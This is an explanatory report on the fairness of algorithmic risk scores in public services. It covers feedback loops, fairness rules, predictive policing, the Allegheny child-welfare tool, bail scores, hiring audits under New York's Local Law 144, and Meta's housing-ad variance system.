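*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* recounts that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a fraud detection system disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities, and that wrongful accusations had devastating financial consequences. A wrongly accused family may fall behind on rent or move house repeatedly as a result. A model that treats those events as warning signs would then give the family a higher score, and the score might even be accurate. Better records can't fix this, because the error was in how the agency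 treated the family earlier.

Feedback can also reduce bias. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a platform at first underestimated one group's interest in a video, but accurate new observations gradually removed the error.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it predicts are risky, which makes them more likely to default.

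Suppose a benefits agency gives out repayable advances and predicts who will fall behind on repayments. In one group, 10% would fall behind under normal terms. The agency demands faster repayment from people with higher scores, which adds to their risk:

actual risk = 10% + 0.5 × score

The first model gives the group a score of 10%, and 15% fall behind. The retrained model gives the group 15%, and 17.5% fall behind. With further retraining, the score rises towards 20%, where the prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. An auditor would find it perfectly calibrated, even though the agency's terms cause half of the missed payments. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces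 are always consistent with its predictions.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model's weights change. The *loss* is the measure of error that training minimises; γ is how sharply it curves around the best weights, and β is how strongly its slope depends on the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.5 for the repayment example. If every point of score added a full point of risk, the scores would instead rise by ten points a round until they reached 100%.

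A newer theorem in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, such as the 10% who would fall behind anyway. With suitable limits on the model's weights, retraining then converges to the direction of that part, however strong the model's influence. This could help an agency rank people by their underlying risk, but the agency would still have to change its repayment terms to stop causing missed payments.

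### When a fairness rule harms the group it protects

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how fairness rules affect people after the decision. They modelled a bank whose loans raise the credit scores of people who repay and lower the scores of people who default.

Take an invented public lender. Repaying a loan raises a person's score by 10 points, and defaulting lowers it by 20. In a group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. A loan changes their scores by an average of +7, +1 and −8 points respectively. If the lender starts with the safest borrowers, the effect on the whole group depends on how far down it goes:

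| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| **20%** | +1.4 |
| **50%** | +1.7 |
| **71%** | about 0 |
| **80%** | −0.7 |

Without a fairness rule, a cautious lender might lend to 20% of a group. A rule that requires equal lending rates across groups would help this group if it raised the rate to 50%, but would lower the group's average score if it raised the rate to 80%.

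Liu and colleagues proved that a fairness rule causes this kind of harm when it pushes a group's selection rate past the point where the average change in the group's scores turns negative. Requiring equal selection rates will cause this harm if the protected group is a small enough part of the population and lending to it at the other group's usual rate would lower its scores. The lender must choose one rate for both groups, and the smaller the protected group is, the closer that rate will be to the larger group's usual rate. A rule that equalises lending among people who would repay can cause the same harm, and neither rule is always safer. If the lender underestimates the protected group's ability to repay, fairness rules help in a wider range of cases.

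The model covers a single round and assumes that being refused a loan doesn't affect anyone's score. The researchers tested it on real credit scores from 2003, but modelled later score changes rather than observing them. In public services, the result matters mainly where being selected can leave someone worse off, as with a repayable advance. A call offering rental assistance is unlikely to leave a tenant worse off, so a rule that increases such calls to one group wouldn't harm that group in this way.

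### What researchers have seen in the field

Semsar and colleagues note that few studies have examined how such biases develop over time in real deployments. Their study uses real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore. It compares PredPol, a commercial crime forecasting system, with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recent crime was densest. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five of eight scenarios, but its bias grew faster. In some scenarios the loop sent more police to White neighbourhoods.

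These results suggest that an agency can't avoid feedback just by giving up its model, and that it can't assume which group will suffer. But the simulation treats police records as the true pattern of crime and assumes that patrols never prevent crime.

Real police patrols may prevent some of the crime that an algorithm forecasts. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) report in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* that patrols based on an algorithm's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. When patrols prevent the forecast crime, the forecast looks wrong afterwards, which works against a runaway feedback loop. But the size of the effect is doubtful. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* points out that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, and that a randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop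 in property crime.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) tested for racial bias in Los Angeles by comparing arrests on days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with arrests on days when human analysts did. According to Semsar and colleagues, the study found no sign of racial bias but did not examine where police concentrate after long use of the algorithm. The comparison also can't reveal a bias that the algorithm and the analysts share.

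The closest field evidence that scores can affect the records used to calculate them comes from Chicago, where police listed the people they considered most at risk of involvement in gun violence. *Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation of the 2013 pilot, found that people on the list became more likely to be arrested for a shooting. It suggests that some officers may have used the list to find suspects. If so, high scores led to arrests, which could raise the same people's scores in later versions that used arrests as an input.

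A feedback loop can form only if staff act on the scores. In Plainfield, New Jersey, predictive policing software produced more than 23,000 predictions, but the police logged 212 patrols of predicted locations, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023).

All of this field evidence is about policing. Unlike police forces, benefits agencies usually record checks that find nothing. But Rotterdam and the DWP both trained models on the outcomes of earlier checks, so a feedback loop could form once checks prompted by the model enter the training data. An agency can look for this by comparing successive versions of its model. If a district's share of flags keeps rising while random checks show a steady error rate there, feedback is a likely cause.

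### Remedies and what they cost

Random checks produce labels that don't depend on the scores. Suppose a city checks 400 applications a year, and 30% of the checks chosen by its model find an error, compared with 10% of random checks. If the city makes 40 of the 400 checks random, it will find about 112 errors a year instead of 120, and eight more people with correct applications will be checked.

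Revelas and colleagues propose a compromise that gives everyone some chance of being checked but makes checks more likely for people with high scores. Suppose an agency can check one of ten claims, and one has a 50% chance of being fraudulent while the others have a 10% chance each. The agency would find fraud 50% of the time if it always checked the riskiest claim, but only 24% of the time if it chose claims with probabilities proportional to their scores. It would therefore detect about half as much fraud in exchange for better data.

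*Weighting by the chance of being checked* corrects records that the agency already has:

weight = 1 / chance of being checked

In year four, applicants in East had a 34% chance of a check and those in West had a 6% chance. The 34 errors found in East therefore represent an estimated 100 errors, as do the six found in West. The estimate for West depends on very few cases. Staff could easily have found three or nine errors there by chance, which would have made the estimate 50 or 150. The method also requires the agency to record each person's chance of being checked, and it fails when that chance is zero, as it is for everyone below a strict threshold.

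*Keeping model-driven cases out of training* stops the model from learning from its own selections, but it discards most of the labels. With 40 random checks a year and a 10% error rate, the city would need 50 years to collect 200 examples of errors. A national agency could collect them much faster. A smaller agency would probably do better to keep all its cases and weight them.

These methods all assume that investigators are equally thorough with every group, and they can't undo changes in people's circumstances. To do that, the agency has to change how it treats people it flags, for example by continuing to pay them during a check and accepting that it won't recover every overpayment.

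## How caseworkers and earlier selection steps change outcomes

A model can score people only after they have applied or someone has reported them, and staff usually decide what happens next. Each of these steps can widen or narrow disparities between groups, so the disparity in outcomes may be larger or smaller than the disparity in the model's scores.

### How gaps multiply

Suppose an employment service fills vacancies in three steps. A search tool finds profiles, an employee picks a shortlist from them, and the employer chooses whom to interview. At each step, half of the remaining men and 45% of the remaining women get through, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's.

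| | Men | Women | Women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| **Found by the search** | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| **Shortlisted** | 250 | 203 | 0.81 |
| **Interviewed** | 125 | 91 | 0.73 |

When a process selects people in several steps, the ratio between two groups' selection rates for the whole process is the product of the ratios at each step. If each of three steps has a ratio of 0.9, the overall ratio is about 0.73, so the process fails the four-fifths rule even though each step passes it. Disparities also multiply when people are selected for investigation. If members of one group are 1.2 times as likely as others to be sent forward at each of three steps, they are 1.73 times as likely to be investigated.

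The effects of different steps can also cancel out. If women pass the search at 0.8 times the men's rate and the shortlist at 1.25 times the men's rate, the overall rates are equal, but any qualified women the search wrongly dropped still missed their chance. If the search did drop such women, those it kept may be stronger candidates than the men, and a fair employee would then shortlist a larger share of them.

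### Reports of neglect in Allegheny County

The best-studied example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania. When someone reports concerns about a child, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to *screen in* the report (investigate the family), and a supervisor decides. The tool gives them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. If a report involves several children, staff see only the highest score.

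Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that a score above 17 usually makes an investigation the default, which staff can override only with a supervisor's approval. The tool does not use race as an input, and the investigators who visit the family never see the score. State law requires an investigation of certain abuse allegations whatever the score, so the tool mainly affects reports of neglect.

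Much of the racial disparity arises before the tool runs. Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but about half of the reports involve a Black child. That is very roughly six times as many reports per resident as for everyone else, though the gap per child may be smaller if Black residents are younger on average. In 2016–18, staff then screened in Black children at about 1.2 times the rate for white children, so an audit of the screening step alone would miss most of the disparity in who gets investigated. Some of the difference in reports may reflect greater need, since poverty increases the risk of maltreatment, but several studies also suggest that doctors report suspected abuse more readily when the child is Black.

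The tool's first version predicted both whether a child would be removed from home and whether someone would report the child again. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a report on the second version, says that incoming reports are the most racially disproportionate step, so a model that predicts them tends to over-represent Black children. High scores could also reflect custody disputes in which parents kept reporting each other. Later versions predict only removal, according to the county's research summary, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

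### When the displayed score was wrong

For more than a year after the August 2016 launch, a technical fault set some of the model's inputs to zero, so staff saw wrong scores in some cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) tested whether staff noticed by comparing recalculated scores with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

Staff responded to the tool: they still screened in about 45% of reports overall, but for reports in the default-investigation range the rate rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. They also noticed many of the errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the other reports in that range. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services,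 compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have been well chosen.

Staff were less effective at protecting families from scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all reports the tool marked for default investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. In the lower score ranges, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear correction of scores that were too high.

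The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because staff could still see the correct records in another system. Bias learned from a target or label leaves no such discrepancy. If a model gives a poor family a high score because the county has more records on poor families, a screener who checks the records will find that they match the score.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of the county, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. As those senior workers leave, the county may lose some of its ability to spot bad scores.

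### The score alone and the workers' decisions

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of screening in every child who scored 15 or more. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the work. The table shows the share of children screened in:

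| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score alone, original data** | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 points |
| **Workers, original data** | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| **Score alone, corrected data** | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| **Workers, corrected data** | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

In the corrected data, the hypothetical policy would have screened in about 59% of these children, while the workers screened in 47%. The two are therefore not fully comparable, but the score still produces a racial gap at a stricter threshold. The range for default investigation, which covers only 27% of the children, contained 32.5% of the Black children and 20.8% of the white children, a gap of 11.7 points. The finding that using the score alone would have produced more inequality than the workers' decisions did seems well supported.

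But a smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better. If the workers had followed the score in 40% of cases and decided the other 60% at random, the gap would have shrunk from 17.9 points to 7.2, almost exactly what happened. Measures of accuracy don't show whether the workers improved on the score either. In the original data, the score alone was right more often than the workers (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the corrected data it was right less often (48.4% against 50.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. The outcomes they measured, removal and new reports, also depend partly on whether the county investigated.

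Interviews with 13 workers and supervisors suggest that their decisions weren't random. Nine of them said the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services and too low if they didn't. A family that pays for a private therapist, for example, leaves no record with the county. In one case the researchers watched, the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in investigating the family. Some workers also tried to allow for racial bias in who gets reported. The interviews took place in 2021, three years after the decisions in the data, so they offer a plausible explanation but can't confirm it.

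### Did the tool narrow the gap?

Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison with the score alone as "purely theoretical", because the county never intended the tool to work without human supervision. The three researchers, two of whom helped develop the tool, instead examine whether staff treated Black and white families more equally with it than without it. Using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, they find that the tool reduced the gap in screening, which was about 11 percentage points, by 3.3 points. They also find that the gap in how often children were taken from their homes within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half.

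Both sides could be right, because scores can be more unequal than staff decisions and still make those decisions more equal. Suppose that without the tool, staff investigate 70% of the highest-risk Black families and 55% of the highest-risk white families. If the default raises both rates to 75%, the gap among these families disappears, even though more Black families than white families get high scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in the default-investigation range, where screening rates rose for both groups but slightly more for white children.

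Showing that the tool caused the change is harder. The county introduced it for all reports at once, and Cheng and colleagues point out that other policies and practices changed around the same time. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, the gap was 7.8 points in the 19 months before the launch and 7.1 points afterwards, a much smaller drop. They counted children instead of reports and used a shorter period before the launch. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked that screening rates for the two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, which supports their interpretation.

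Randomised trials elsewhere give some support to the idea that a score need not make staff less fair:

- Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report on 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care or gave them services. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.
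- *Better Together* (2025), by Grimon and Mills, found that access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. But only 4% of the children in that child protection system were Black.

*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) is a non-randomised study of 121 American counties. Where agencies adopted risk-scoring tools, confirmed findings of maltreatment among investigated children fell by about 1%. The decrease was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children.

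Allegheny County still presents its tool as in use. The county Department of Human Services' undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, stresses that the tool supports professional judgment and doesn't replace it. The page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". That is misleading because the model predicts removal from home, which a court decides and which is an imperfect proxy for harm.

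### What caseworkers say when they see a score

Most research infers the effect of scores from records or interviews. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses recordings of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing 207 reports of maltreatment. The county randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20, but only after they had discussed the report and reached an initial view.

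The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores, and readily accepted scores that matched their own view. They found scores in the middle of little use. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. The screen also showed how often children with each score later entered care, which would have helped, but the teams never discussed those percentages.

When the caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually looked for a flaw in the model. They said it relied too heavily on a family's history, gave too much weight to things like alcohol, or didn't take the details of the new report into account. Their criticism was sometimes fair, since the model didn't use the new report. But the caseworkers had little training in how the model worked, and some of their explanations were guesses. In one case they screened out a report with a score of 19 because the family's problems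 were in the past and the agency had already investigated them.

The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had planned to screen out the report until it saw a high score, 16 in one case and 20 in the other. They found no case in which a low score spared a family an investigation. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if staff generally react this way, scores will add investigations without removing unnecessary ones.

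Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical association between scores and decisions. This is surprising, because even caseworkers who ignored the score should tend to agree with it if their decisions and the score reflect the same risk. The sample was so small that the study could have missed a moderate association. The recordings also come from one county soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would watch them.

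Allegheny's staff changed their decisions more than Douglas County's did, perhaps because a high score in Allegheny changes the default decision, and staff need a supervisor's approval to override it. In Douglas County, staff received the score after their discussion and did not have to act on it. Rules like these could lead two agencies using the same model to very different disparities.

### One bail score, different judges

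Kentucky gave its judges a risk score to help them decide which defendants to release before trial. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a 2019 working paper in which Alex Albright found that the racial gap in incarceration increased afterwards, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was black.

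When judges in some counties follow a score's recommendations more often than judges in others, release rates can differ by race even if every judge treats black and white defendants alike. Suppose the score recommends release for 1,000 white and 1,000 black defendants in two counties. The first county has 800 of the white defendants and 200 of the black defendants, and its judges follow the recommendation 80% of the time. The second has the other 200 white and 800 black defendants, and its judges follow it 50% of the time. Across both counties, 74% of the white defendants are released, compared with 56% of the black defendants.

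According to Cheng and colleagues, the Kentucky bail decisions were more unequal than both the score's recommendations and the judges' earlier decisions. In Allegheny, by contrast, they found that the workers' decisions were less unequal than the score.

### Seven steps at Barcelona's employment agency

Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, follows candidates through a process with many steps. The agency uses a commercial platform, TalentClue, to search for candidates. The audit covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The process has seven stages:

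1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters.
4. The analyst runs the search on the platform.
5. The platform returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Analysts can filter by sex and age, but nobody records which filters or keywords they use. The agency also can't see how the platform ranks people or whom it leaves out.

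Overall, the process looks fair to women. They make up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that isn't statistically significant. From these shares, women's hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's. The shortlisting rates look worse:

| Type of vacancy | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Salary below €15,000** | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| **Salary €15,000–24,000** | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
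| **Salary above €24,000** | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| **Part-time** | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| **Full-time** | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men only for the low-paid and part-time jobs. Gender gaps in different sectors also partly cancelled each other out. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted, so their shortlisting rate was less than half of men's. In healthcare, where most of the matched candidates were women, their rate was almost 1.3 times men's.

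The audit also found no candidates aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may not have reached them, the searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. Comparing selection rates would not reveal this absence, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate.

The gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%, and Galdón-Clavell warns that the narrowing may not reflect greater fairness. But halving both groups' rates would only have halved the gap. If there were equal numbers of women and men, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from about 0.69 to 0.87, so women's relative position improved, though the reason is unclear.

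Several problems with the data limit these findings:

- The dataset doesn't include candidates' skills, qualifications or experience, so the auditors couldn't compare equally qualified women and men.
- The agency doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions, which makes the apparent equality in hiring uncertain too.
- The audit reports that 24% of records lack gender and 14.5% lack country of origin. Yet it also puts more than 240,000 entries in each of the two main gender groups, which is nearly all of them. The 24% may refer to a different set of records.
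- Only 285 entries were for non-binary candidates. Their shortlisting rate was 3.51%, or ten entries, against 11.89% for men. One person can have many entries, so a handful of people could account for much of this difference.

The audit can't show how much of any gap comes from the platform, the analysts or the candidates. To find out, the agency would have to record the analysts' searches and the profiles each search left out.

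### Does a human decision remove the harm?

The Swedish and British benefits agencies have defended their models by saying that a human makes the final decision. Human review can protect people from a wrong refusal, but it can't undo the investigation.

Human review also can't help people whom the reviewer never sees. In Allegheny, staff look at every report, so they can investigate a family with a low score. In Barcelona, the analyst sees only the profiles that the search returns. In a typical fraud check, staff can clear people the model wrongly flagged, but they won't find the cases it missed. If a city uses a score to decide whom to call and offer help, the people left off the list depend on someone noticing them some other way.

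Even among the people staff do see, review can create a disparity. The share of honest applicants who end up with a wrong refusal is

share wrongly refused = false positive rate × share of wrong flags that staff uphold

Staff decisions can make outcomes unequal even when a model wrongly flags honest applicants at the same rate in two groups. Suppose that rate is 10%. If staff uphold 10% of the wrong flags in one group and 20% in the other, they wrongly refuse 1% of honest applicants in the first group and 2% in the second.

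Cheng and colleagues quote Ben Green, who writes that most research suggests people "are unable to provide reliable oversight of algorithms". Allegheny is a partial exception, but its staff had advantages that reviewers elsewhere may lack. They could see the underlying records, many had made these decisions before the tool existed, and they could override even the highest scores with a supervisor's approval. A caseworker who has many flagged claims and only a few minutes for each is in a weaker position.

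An agency that relies on this defence should publish how often staff overturn flags in each group, and how often their decisions to overturn prove correct. It can also withhold the score in a random share of cases, as Douglas County did, and compare the gaps between groups when staff see the score and when they don't. This would show whether the score makes staff's decisions more or less equal, but not whether their decisions were fair without it.

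## What pass marks and unstable predictions do to an audit

An agency that publishes its disparities still has to decide how large a gap it will accept. Many audits compare groups' rates and set a pass mark, a limit that the ratio or difference between the rates must not cross. The verdict of such a *disparity audit* can be wrong even if every rate is correct. The pass mark may be too loose, or the result may depend on chance or on how the engineers happened to train the model.

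### The Swedish agency's two-step test

After the inspectorate criticised its model in 2018, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency designed its own test of equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports obtained the document describing the test, but couldn't establish whether the agency had ever used it. Staff would take each group through two steps:

1. They compare the group's share of a random sample with its share of the people the model flagged. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has moved by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency makes no adjustment for that group and skips the second step.
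2. They compare the group's share of all flags with its share of correct flags. The group fails if the two shares differ by more than 10 percentage points.

If a group fails both steps, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway. The agency wouldn't say how often this happens.

The reporters ran the 2017 data through both steps. Only graduates failed the first step, because their share had halved, but they passed the second. The agency could therefore have kept the model unchanged, even though it flagged women, people with a foreign background and people with lower incomes far more often than others.

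The figures for women show how loose the first step is:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of the random sample** | 56% | 44% |
| **Share of flags in 2017** | about 66% | about 34% |
| **Share of flags at the limit of the first step** | 78% | 22% |

Women's share can't double, because twice 56% is more than 100%. It could rise by 30 points to 86% before the model failed for women, but the model would fail for men sooner, when their share halved to 22%. Just short of that limit, the model would flag about 3.5 women for every man, which is what Lighthouse Reports means by "nearly four times as many". Since more women than men apply, a woman would then be about 2.8 times as likely as a man to be flagged.

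The limit also changes with the size of the group, for no obvious reason. The model fails if it flags a group that makes up 10% of applicants at 2.25 times the rate of everyone else, but the limit is 3.5 times for a group that makes up 30%. For two groups of equal size, the limit is three times. If half the applicants earned below the median income, the model's ratio of 2.97 for that group was just low enough to pass.

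The second step is also hard to fail. Women received about 66% of all flags and, given the published precision, about 64% of the correct ones. A fail would require flags on women to be correct about a third less often than flags on men. If a group receives 10% of the flags or less, wrong flags on its members can't cause a fail. Even if every flag on them were wrong, the group's share of correct flags would be zero, at most 10 points below its share of all flags.

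Passing this test therefore doesn't support the agency's conclusion that the model needs no adjustment. Neither step compares groups' chances of being flagged, or checks whether a group that is flagged more often makes correspondingly more mistakes. Lighthouse Reports adds that the test doesn't cover combined groups, such as women with a foreign background, and that a group with equal selection rates skips the second step even if flags on its members are usually wrong.

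### The four-fifths rule since 1978

The four-fifths rule is much stricter, and the Swedish model fails it on selection rates for all four characteristics. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies adopted in 1978 for hiring tests and similar procedures. An employer whose ratio of selection rates falls below 0.80 can still defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and that the business needs it. The rule was therefore meant to start an inquiry, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

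Auditors have since applied the 0.80 mark in settings where it has no legal force. Galdón-Clavell used it as a benchmark for Barcelona's employment agency, but noted that it is not a legal determination. When the mark is used this way, readers can mistake a ratio of 0.81 for proof that a system is fair.

*How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders) gives an example of what the ratio misses. An employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants. Both hiring rates are 50%, so the ratio is 1.0, even though the employer hired 50 men and one woman. The ratio doesn't show why so few women applied. It is also very unstable, because changing the decision on one woman would move the women's rate to 0% or 100%.

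The rule's legal basis in the United States is weakening. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the 1978 guidelines' approach to disparate impact is inconsistent with federal employment law. *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, a summary by the law firm NT Lakis, reports that the federal government's personnel office then removed the guidelines from its hiring rules, effective 31 July. National Law Review reports that the EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, and that its agenda projected final action in November 2026. Auditors can still calculate the ratio whatever happens to the guidelines, but they will need their own argument for why 0.80 is the right threshold.

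### What New York's audit law produced

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, makes such audits compulsory for automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor calculate the selection rates by race and sex and divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The employer must then publish a summary. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

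For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Of 26 employers who answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

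The published results looked excellent, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. These clients had a financial reason not to publish, since the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio could be used as evidence in a more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hid bad results, but the pattern is what one would expect if they did.

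*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because the samples differ and the earlier study's reports contained about 30 ratios each, so a small share of failing ratios can be spread over many audits. Fair tools can also fail by chance. If a fair tool has a 3% chance of falling below 0.8 on each of 20 independent comparisons, 46% of fair tools will fail at least one.

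Missing data made the results even less certain, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose an employer selects 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the group with the highest selection rate has a rate of 55%. The reported ratio of the two rates is 0.91. If another 40 applicants in the first group didn't give their race, its true ratio could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.17. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that people with missing data were distributed across the groups like everyone else.

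Other problems came from the rules or from how auditors applied them:

- Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The two women among 102 applicants in the earlier example are 1.96%, so an auditor could omit them entirely.
- Employers can rely on data pooled from several companies, which may include few or none of their own applicants.
- About 16% of audit reports used test data instead of real applicants. In some cases, the auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator, which says nothing about the tool.
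- For tools that give scores, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the city's proposed measures, argues that such measures can miss differences elsewhere in the scores. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1.0. But if all the scores above 85 belong to men and the employer interviews only those people, no woman gets an interview.

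According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025 and found that the city's helpline had misrouted 75% of test calls. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17. The city had received two complaints.

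The law's categories may also need replacing. They come from annual workforce reports that employers file with the federal government, and EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish these reports. The law firm Seyfarth stresses that the commission's vote only began the process and that employers must still file.

Public bodies could avoid several of these problems. A government can decide which systems need an audit based on what the systems do, rather than letting each agency judge how heavily its staff rely on a score. It can also publish every audit in one register and keep the old ones, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, because some New York employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Wright and colleagues also recommend that employers report how human reviewers treat each group, since an applicant who avoids a biased tool may be assessed by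 a more biased person.

### Meta's target for housing advertisements

An audit can also set a target for how far a system's results may depart from a baseline. The best-documented example comes from a private company rather than a public service. In 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over alleged discrimination in how it delivered housing ads. To settle the case, Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System.

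"Variance" here means a gap between two audiences. The *eligible share* is a group's share of all the advertisements that Meta showed, over the previous 30 days, to people who fit the advertiser's targeting. The *delivered share* is its share of the times Meta showed this particular advertisement. The gap is

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, and an advertisement goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. The settlement required a variance of at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, and by estimated race for 81% of them.

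Meta meets the target by changing bids in the automatic auction that advertisements enter each time a user opens a page. The system raises or lowers an advertisement's bid to shift delivery towards the eligible shares. It doesn't use the viewer's sex or race to choose the bid, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* points out that if the system reaches its goal, the effect is the same as if it used them.

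Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found three weaknesses in the target. It counts how many times Meta shows an advertisement, not how many people see it, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. It also counts large and small advertisements equally. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all showings, so Meta could meet the race target while leaving most showings uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it did. Finally, Meta can close a gap between groups by showing an advertisement less to the better-served group, without showing it more to anyone else.

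The researchers tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as hair care and university courses. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the average results with the system on, so those results may look closer to the target than they were.

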